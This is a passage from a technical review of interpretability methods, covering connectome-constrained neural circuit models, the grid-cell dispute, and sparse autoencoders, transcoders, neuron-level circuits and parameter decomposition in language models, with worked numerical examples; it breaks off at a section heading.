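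The best explainer from an unrestricted search predicted activity under the familiar conditions almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply under the fourth condition. Its false loops suggest that it had used the units' own past activity in place of the sensory signals that drove them. This shortcut works well when the stimulus is steady, because activity that was high a moment ago will usually still be high.

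In a second search, the researchers specified only which connections were permitted, so the search had to find their signs and strengths as well as the nonlinear functions. The best result's error in connectivity, as measured by the Jacobian, was less than a thirtieth of the unrestricted explainer's, and its error in predicting how the circuit recovers from a perturbation was less than a fifth of the unrestricted explainer's.

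This is strong evidence that a wiring diagram can help a fitting procedure find a mechanism. However, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* reports that the search was also given hints about the order of the processing stages and the role of each input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring. The hints also ruled out loops within the population, which is where the first explainer had put them. The search discovered the signs and relative strengths, but not the absence of those loops.

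When the researchers ran the true circuit without its sensory signals, it predicted activity worse than a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its recent average. The circuit's activity dies away without input, while the real activity continued because the stimulus did. Someone who compared the circuit with the baseline by prediction error would have rejected an explainer with exactly the right equations.

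### Wiring and a task in the fly

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the fruit fly's visual system using a connectome, a measured map of the synapses between neurons. They fit the model without any recordings of neural activity. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 free parameters, because neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting voltage. The strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, with one scale factor for each pair of connected types.

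The researchers set these parameters by training the network to detect motion in videos. They did this 50 times and compared the ten best networks with results from 26 experimental studies. The typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening is known. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving bright and dark edges. The units were much simpler than real neurons, so approximate units were enough for these predictions when the connections were right.

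Lappalainen and colleagues then removed some of the information:

- Networks with the full wiring but random cell and synapse properties still predicted the preference for brightening or darkening. They predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly.
- Networks that had only the connections between cell types, and not between individual cells, predicted activity poorly even after training.
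- Networks with the correct signs predicted the preference for brightening or darkening even when training had to determine the synapse counts.
- Networks with the connections between individual cells but no synapse counts predicted which cells respond selectively to direction, but not which direction they prefer.

These results are more useful than the overall accuracy because they show which claims each structural fact supports. They also show that grouping neurons by type matters, since merging all excitatory cells into one type and all inhibitory cells into another made the predictions about as poor as those from random parameters.

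Even with all this information, the 50 networks did not all learn the same mechanism. In some, the T4c cell preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly. In others, it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the wrong groups were only about 0.4% and 1.1% worse. In the group that preferred downward motion, two cell types that inhibit T4 had swapped preferences for brightening and darkening. Recording T4c alone would rule out the wrong groups and so reveal the preferences of both inhibitory types.

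The researchers suspected that sparse wiring helped, since fewer connections leave fewer strengths to estimate. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, copying each network's pattern of connections and training the copy on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85. When 80% existed, the median correlation was only 0.38. When the copies also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. These networks had no loops, however, so the result may not carry over to recurrent circuits.

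### Same wiring, different dynamics

Recurrent circuits can behave differently even when their connections are identical. Suppose two neurons excite each other with a known weight of 1, but we don't know their gains, g₁ and g₂, which multiply the input each one receives. The longest time constant is

τ / (1 − √(g₁g₂))

The circuit's time constant is 2τ if both gains are 0.5 and 10τ if both are 0.9. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but the circuit with the higher gains retains its input much longer.

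Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of this ambiguity in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. Beiran's talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes their set-up, in which a student network learns to reproduce the activity of a teacher network that has the same connectivity but different neuron and synapse properties. Beiran reports that the connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task.

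Recordings can supply much of what is missing. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarises the theoretical work as showing that recording a small subset of neurons can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. This result is more hopeful than that of Qian and colleagues because the wiring is known, so the recorded neurons only have to determine the remaining properties. When the wiring is unknown, a few recorded neurons do not rule out false loops.

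A partial recording can determine a circuit's timescale without determining every neuron's activity. In the two-neuron example, we can stimulate neuron 1 briefly and record only its response. That response depends on the product g₁g₂, so we can infer the time constant of the whole circuit from it, but not how strongly neuron 2 responds. Gains of 0.81 and 1 give exactly the same recording as gains of 1 and 0.81, but neuron 2 is about 23% more active in the first case.

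### The dispute over grid cells

Structural assumptions can also enter a model through its training target. Grid cells fire when an animal is at any of several places that form a triangular lattice. Several groups trained recurrent networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units that resembled grid cells. Some researchers took this as evidence that grid cells arise because the brain needs to track position.

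Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many settings and found that most learned to track position but few developed grid-like units. The lattices depended on particular choices, especially which simulated place-cell responses the researchers trained the network to predict. Lattices appeared when these responses had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround of suitable widths. On this view, the earlier researchers had built in much of what they later presented as a result.

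Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed one of the models, replied in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear in Trained Path Integrators* that their earlier theory already predicted which settings would produce lattices, and that the new simulations agreed with it. In that theory, the place-cell responses set the spacing of the pattern, and requiring activity to be non-negative favours a triangular lattice. Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and another coauthor answered that this confirmed their point, since the decisive conditions had little to do with tracking position. They also disputed how accurately the theory predicted the results.

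The two sides disagree less about the simulations than about what the simulations explain. A theory that correctly predicts when lattices appear makes the results less arbitrary than the objection first suggests, but its assumptions then need evidence. If lattices require place cells with an inhibitory surround, researchers need independent evidence that the brain's place cells provide such a signal. The networks' success at tracking position is not that evidence, because networks without lattices also succeed.

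### Which structural facts constrain mechanism

Knowing which individual neurons connect, with what sign and, for some predictions, how strongly, narrowed down the mechanism most. Knowing which cell types connect, or that a circuit's activity is low-dimensional, narrowed it much less. When neurons were missing from the recording, models could contain false loops even if they used the right unit equation.

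Signs are useful, but a connectome doesn't contain them directly. The review *Connectomes* explains that modellers infer a connection's sign from the neurotransmitter they think the cell releases, so a mistake there changes the simulated dynamics. They also estimate strengths from synapse counts, using an assumed rule that is probably too simple. In the zebrafish study, the fitting procedure could recover the signs, but it had recordings of every unit and known inputs. Where those are missing, stimulation is the most direct substitute. In the three-neuron circuit, stimulating neuron 1 and watching neuron 2 would show that there is no connection, even without recording the third neuron.

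## Sparsity assumptions and the features they create

Researchers who train SAEs and transcoders with a sparsity penalty assume that the target network represents each input with a few features from a large set. They have usually not measured whether it does, whereas a connectome can show independently that a circuit has few connections. If the assumption is false, training still produces a sparse explainer, but some of its features may have no counterpart in the target.

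### Sparse coding of images

The idea comes from Olshausen and Field, whose model of natural images developed edge filters much like those of V1 neurons. In the 1990s, they looked for a set of patterns from which one could rebuild any natural image by adding up a few of them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the general problem, known as sparse coding, as

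minimise Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the images x. The columns of D are the patterns, which all images share, and each image has its own code z, which gives the amount of each pattern.

Olshausen and Field fitted their model to images, so their result primarily shows that images have a sparse description in terms of edges. V1 might have similar filters because it minimises activity or, as Cao and Yamins suggest, because later areas need them. Olshausen and Field left the question open in the title of their 1997 paper, "Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set: A strategy employed by V1?"

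A sparse description also doesn't determine the mechanism that computes it. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness a and b, and D contains three patterns of length 1: the first pixel alone, the second alone, and both together. If we ignore the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, the best code is

z₁ = ReLU(a − b), z₂ = ReLU(b − a), z₃ = √2 min(a, b)

For a = 3 and b = 1, the code is 2, 0 and 1.41, which totals 3.41. Without the joint pattern, the total would be 4. The optimisation uses the joint pattern because it lowers total activity, even if the process that generated the image set the two pixels independently.

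No single ReLU unit can compute min(a, b) from the pixels, because a ReLU is zero on one side of its boundary and min(a, b) is not. Sparse coding programs usually find the code through many small adjustments. A brain circuit might make these adjustments by having neurons inhibit one another over time. An SAE has only one hidden layer, so, as Hindupur and colleagues point out, it may not reach the sparse coding solution.

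### A feature for one repeated input

The same pressure toward sparsity produces the memorising transcoder in Olah's toy model. The target network computes |x| on each coordinate with the units ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). When the transcoder is trained only on inputs whose coordinates are each either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, it learns almost exactly the target's own units.

Olah then replaced a share of the training inputs with copies of a single point p, which is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. When copies made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

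p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, it is silent whenever only one or two coordinates are nonzero. At p, the product p·x is 3, so the feature has activity 1 and writes the correct answer. The target needs three active units for this input, and the transcoder needs one. Its ordinary features for those three coordinates also changed, so that they stayed silent at p.

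The transcoder memorises the repeated point only if its training data contains that point and training rewards sparse activity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. This makes sense because the feature helps only by reducing the penalty, and it does so too rarely to matter unless the point is repeated.

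A datapoint feature is sometimes correct, because language models memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. The feature is wrong here only because the target treats p like any other input. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training data would weaken the first condition, but researchers would see less of the text the target is most likely to have memorised.

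### Matching the Jacobian

The transcoder's output at p is correct, so the reconstruction error there can't reveal the datapoint feature, but small changes around p can. If we lower the first coordinate from 1 to 0.5, the target's first three outputs become (0.5, 1, 1). With λ = 1 and b = 2, the datapoint feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its single activation scales all three outputs.

The Jacobian records these dependencies. For the first three coordinates at p, the target's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while all nine entries of the datapoint feature's Jacobian are 1. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference to the training loss:

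‖J_MLP − J_Transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. In our example, six entries are off by 1, so the penalty is 6. The target's own three units would have a penalty of 0, so if the penalty is weighted heavily enough, it outweighs the datapoint feature's advantage in sparsity.

Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises the average of

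‖J_MLP v − J_Transcoder v‖²

which is the same up to a constant. We can check this with vectors whose three entries are each 1 or −1. The squared difference is 12 for the two vectors whose entries all have the same sign and 4 for the other six, which averages to 6.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated. The method suits ReLU layers because their Jacobian is a sum over the active units, each contributing its output weights times its input weights. Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change this sum, so two layers can be compared without first matching their units. Shabalin and Piotrowski make this comparison for transcoders trained on Google's Gemma models.

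A transcoder could make its Jacobian appear correct by learning a feature with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a feature is barely active, so an ordinary sparsity penalty has little effect on it. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped.

Olah also thinks a transcoder shouldn't perfectly match the Jacobian of a target that is in superposition. Suppose one feature occupies ten neurons that also help represent other features. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, for the feature's direction, and nine small ones that are a side effect of sharing neurons. On this view, an explainer has no reason to copy the small ones.

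Ignoring the small responses is sensible for someone who wants a list of features. But the responses are real, and anyone who pushed the layer's input in one of the corresponding directions would see them. Ignoring them also means relying on superposition, itself a hypothesis, to decide which mismatches count as errors.

### The geometry behind each activation function

An SAE's activation function also adds assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues study when a learned feature can respond to only one concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features are each active for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so they can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. For instance, if three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, any ReLU feature that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or at 3.

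TopK SAEs can have more flexible boundaries because a feature stays active only if its activation is among the k largest. They work best when concepts differ in direction. But they use the same number of features for every input, which is a poor fit if some concepts need many more dimensions than others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on all of a concept's examples and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

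They then designed an SAE without these two limitations, called SpaDE. It measures the squared distance from the input to each of a set of learned points, and an activation function called sparsemax turns the distances into activities that sum to 1, most of them zero. With learned points at 1, 2 and 3 and a scaling factor of 1, an input of 2 activates only the second feature, while an input of 2.2 activates the second at 0.8 and the third at 0.2. In the first test, SpaDE had features with perfect scores on both clusters. It also had the cleanest features for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for object classes in an image model.

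SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes split a single concept into special cases. The tests used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be about several things at once. The tests are good evidence that the activation function influences which concepts an SAE finds, but weaker evidence that SpaDE would be the best choice for a language model.

The problem probably does arise in language models, some of which represent the days of the week as points around a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to describe such a shape, either by a few directions whose combinations contain it or by landmark points along it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they would give a reader very different lists of features.

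### Too few active features

Researchers also have to choose how many features may be active per input on average, a number they call L0. They often treat it as a free choice between accuracy and simplicity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the wrong choice changes what the features mean.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. A second SAE started from the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and it mixed part of the first feature into each of its features for the other four. When the first feature was changed so that it tended not to occur with the others, the SAE mixed in a negative component of it instead. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might then include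 a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

A case with two features shows why training favours the mixture. Let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Suppose A accompanies B half the time and is otherwise rare, and the SAE can use only one feature per input. If it uses the true direction of B, the squared error is 0 when B occurs alone and 1 when both occur, an average of 0.5. With the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8), the errors are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.2. Tilting the direction towards A by a small angle θ lowers the error on joint inputs by about 2θ and raises the error on inputs with B alone by about θ², so even a slight tilt helps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

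This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is by their error at a given L0. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers set L0 to 5. The trained SAE had mixed features but a lower error than the correct dictionary, 2.73 compared with 4.88. Setting L0 too high also produced some mixed features but left many correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. SAEs that started with too low an L0 still had many wrong features after the researchers raised it to 11.

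Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between an SAE's feature directions, since SAE features that mix the same underlying features point in similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few SAE features also worked best around that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the overlap in Gemma stays low over a wide range of L0 values. The method also assumes that a language model has one definite list of features, as the toy models do by construction.

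### Absorption

An SAE can reconstruct every input perfectly and still have misleading features if some concepts imply others. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. A faithful SAE would use two features for it, one for the word and one for the initial letter. But if the feature for "short" includes both directions, the SAE can produce the same reconstruction with the "starts with S" feature off, using one active feature instead of two.

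*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect absorption and demonstrated it in a toy model with four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

They found the "short" example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One of its features was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the one a linear probe used to detect an initial S. But the feature was about five times as active as the main S feature normally was, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on Gemma's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the S direction from the feature, switching it off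 no longer mattered.

Gemma therefore does use the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE represents that fact in a feature with a different label. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language model SAEs and found absorption in every one. How much absorption matters depends on what the SAE is used for. For example, someone who monitored a model with a "deception" feature could miss a specific kind of deception that had its own feature.

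Larger SAEs may recover some of the lost general features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. The best feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew, then improved in the largest ones. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared, so overly strict sparsity had probably caused it. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. However, Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing the size or sparsity wouldn't be enough, and a better average score doesn't rule out gaps like the one for "short".

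### Disagreement between training runs

If SAEs discovered the target's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

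When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, only 30% of the features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so any single SAE misses features that another would find. TopK SAEs agreed with each other less than ReLU SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

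Later work suggests that the disagreement is concentrated in less important features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. This held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

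The unstable features of different runs also spanned similar subspaces, so they may cover the same region of activation space along different axes.

Peng and colleagues go further and argue that language models do build their representations from a fixed list of features. They prove that, if so, an SAE too small for the whole list should still recover the most common features. Consistent with this, about 70% of the feature directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different text datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas the main directions from principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity assumption, usually had almost no matches. Paulo and Belrose's lower figures are compatible with these results if large SAEs contain many rare features that vary from run to run.

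This is the best evidence that SAE features aren't arbitrary. But explainers that share an assumption can agree because of it. If we retrained Olah's transcoder many times with the same repeated point, it would presumably learn the same datapoint feature each time.

### Random baselines

Similar scores on standard tests don't show that two SAEs have learned the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B came close to the reference on reconstruction and several other tests, but just 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

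Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, all four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. A TopK SAE recovered 43%.

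The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama while limiting what parts of the SAEs could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken in Paris.

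However, the soft-frozen SAEs aren't fully random. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so these SAEs could learn a lot. With a completely frozen decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one kind of SAE. So training does improve the features, but the usual tests can't show whether an SAE has found the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

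### Prediction and steering

Many researchers defend sparse features because they help predict and change what a model does. Shi and colleagues survey the field and its failures at length, but still conclude that recovered features are useful for detecting concepts and intervening on models in particular settings. In the factual editing test, for example, a trained SAE can often change one attribute of a city without changing the others, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2's predictions got noticeably worse without the stable features.

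Sparse methods also do better when their assumption is true. *Sparse Transformer* describes a language model whose MLP layers add up a small number of vectors by design, so researchers know which vectors an explainer should find. Neither a transcoder nor an SAE recovered these vectors exactly, but the transcoder came closer, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher.

Steering has a more mixed record. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 explains many disappointing results, because strengthening a mixed feature pushes the model towards several concepts at once. Such a combination, for example a token that means dog, cat, bird and fish, may never have appeared in training.

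Even successful steering shows only that a direction affects the output. It doesn't show that the target uses that direction as a unit. In Olah's toy model, strengthening the datapoint feature would move the output towards p, as its label suggests, even though the target has no such feature.

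## Explainers built from the target's own neurons and weights

A transcoder can contain a datapoint feature because training can place features in any direction, whether or not the target has a unit in that direction. Researchers can remove that freedom by building the explainer from the target's own neurons or weights. They can also train a new target whose neurons and weights are easy to interpret. Both approaches avoid the mismatch in form, but neither makes an ordinary network simple.

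### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are already close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 open transcoders, two of them cross-layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because a strongly active neuron has a different input direction in each case. A transcoder feature is a "neuron feature" if its encoder matches a neuron's input direction and its decoder matches the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.7.

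Neuron features were a small part of the dictionary, but on average they were active more than ten times as often as the other features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 7% of the features in the second half of the model's layers and 53% of the feature activity there. They accounted for more than half of the feature activity in those later layers in seven of the 13 transcoders, but only 14% in one for a small Qwen model.

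The neuron features also account for almost all of the transcoder's success in matching how the MLP layer's output responds to small changes in input. Olah uses the mismatch between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer as a training penalty, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between them after training. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's similarity to the MLP layer was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

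This measure doesn't penalise a feature for combining neurons, as long as it combines them in the way the layer does, even though the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally, with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. A feature that copies one neuron has a similarity of 0.1 to the full Jacobian. A feature that reads the sum of two neurons' input directions and writes the sum of their output directions also scores 0.1.

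### Stable features and random starts

Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated Paulo and Belrose's test, training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest pair, with a million features each, about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. Only about 10,500 of these (48%) were neuron features, even though the total is close to the 20,480 units obtained by splitting the layer's 10,240 neurons by sign. In transcoders with 32,000 features, 78% of the matched features were neuron features.

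These were TopK transcoders, but a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they cannot explain the other stable features. These might reflect real structure spread over several neurons, or a bias that both training runs share. Until someone finds out which, the claim that transcoders reliably learn little besides neurons holds only for some training methods.

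The starting weights strongly affect the result of TopK training, evidently because the objective leaves many encoder directions undetermined. After a random start, features that did not match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, while those that matched one had moved almost completely away from theirs. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of features with a final encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner.

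### Pruned neurons in place of a transcoder

If neuron features account for most of the transcoder's performance, one could leave out the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons for each token, perhaps 64 out of 10,240. Without any correction, this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the layer's output, so predicting the mean output every time would have been more accurate.

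Adding one trained linear map after the pruned neurons brought the model's next-token predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction of the layer's output was still worse. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

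The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions, whereas standard transcoder training optimises only for reconstruction and sparsity. The map is also dense, with 2,560 × 2,560 weights in Gemma 3 4B, and nobody has explained what it does.

### What single neurons miss

Transcoder features isolate some concepts that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and picked the feature or neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did. A classifier that combined eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the information was present but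 spread across several neurons. The training method also mattered, since an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B succeeded on only 2.6% of the pairs.

In another example, a prompt asks Gemma to translate the Russian word for "red", and three neurons in layer 22 respond. One is also active on "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted". A transcoder has features that are active only on "red". One feature's output direction has a cosine similarity of 0.73 to its closest neuron and 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons. An explainer limited to single neurons would miss this combination.

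Early layers seem to rely on such combinations more. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for almost none of the activity in the first layers and more than half from the middle onwards. Even in late layers, a neuron's meaning is clearest at high activations. A language model could tell two neurons apart as well as it could two transcoder features when it saw only their strongest examples, but it did worse on neurons when the examples covered the whole range of activations.

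Addition in Llama 3.1 8B shows why transcoder features that don't closely match neurons are hard to dismiss. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them lowered accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same subspace, and removing them all lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard those 24 as artefacts of training, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone.

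Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge further limits to the study. They tested dense base models, mostly on English text, and considered only strong activations on single tokens. They assessed faithfulness with Jacobians rather than interventions, and interpretability with automated measures rather than human judges.

### A copy of the same form

One experiment tested whether sharing the target's functional form is enough to recover its neurons. A new gated MLP layer was trained to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, with the same activation function and the same number of neurons. The copy explained 97.7% of the variance in the layer's output, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. With half as many neurons in the copy, 28% of the originals had a close match. With an eighth as many, 0.9% did, although that copy still explained about 85% of the variance.

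The neurons that contributed the most activity were the most likely to reappear in the student. Others seemed to be represented by several student neurons. An explainer can therefore have the right activation function and depth and predict very well, but still distribute the computation differently across its neurons. The only way to be sure an explainer has the target's neurons is to build it from them instead of training new ones.

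### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do use them. They looked for small circuits and tested each one with every other unit held at its average activity. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, a circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing active)

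A perfect circuit scores 1. The same ratio was also measured with only the circuit switched off. In that test it should be 0, because the remaining units should contribute nothing.

Earlier studies had found that neuron circuits were much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices in those studies. The first was to use the outputs of MLP layers, which mix all the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. The second was the method for estimating each neuron's influence. They replaced it with one that treats the network as linear around the current input by holding parts of each nonlinear step fixed. This linear approximation doesn't have the network's functional form, but they used it only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuit in the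 original model.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", and SAE circuits were no smaller.

They then asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed groups for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin", much like the groups others had found in another model with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made it answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions.

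This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since the interventions acted on the model's own units. The full circuit is messier than the six groups make it look. The researchers chose the groups by hand, excluded 12 neurons from their circuits, and found that changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

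### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. It splits the target's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so any combination of components is a network with the same architecture. The method also needs some measure of simplicity, because a single component containing all the weights would add up to the original without explaining anything.

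*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, with the aim of minimising the total complexity, in bits, of the components that the network uses on each input. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it, this first version selected the most important components for an input, ran the network with only those, and trained them to give the original output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a stricter version, which writes each weight matrix as

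W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent c reads its input along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. The matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number g_c from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a strength m_c between g_c and 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. An important subcomponent (g_c = 1) therefore stays fully on, while an unimportant one (g_c = 0) can take any strength from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations of strengths to test them all, so the method uses random ones along with others that an optimiser finds to change the output as much as possible. Two more penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low and discourage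 any one of them from serving several unrelated purposes.

The requirement to work under any combination is meant to rule out lookup tables. Suppose part of the target copies a two-dimensional vector. Two subcomponents, one per coordinate, can describe this. A lookup table might instead have one subcomponent for each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each copying whatever lies along its own direction. For the third input, the third subcomponent alone gives the right answer, so the table needs only one active subcomponent where the correct description needs two. But if the other two are also on, they add (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), doubling the output to (1.2, 1.6). The table therefore fails the requirement, whereas the correct description still gives the right output when all its subcomponents are on.

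### A decomposed language model

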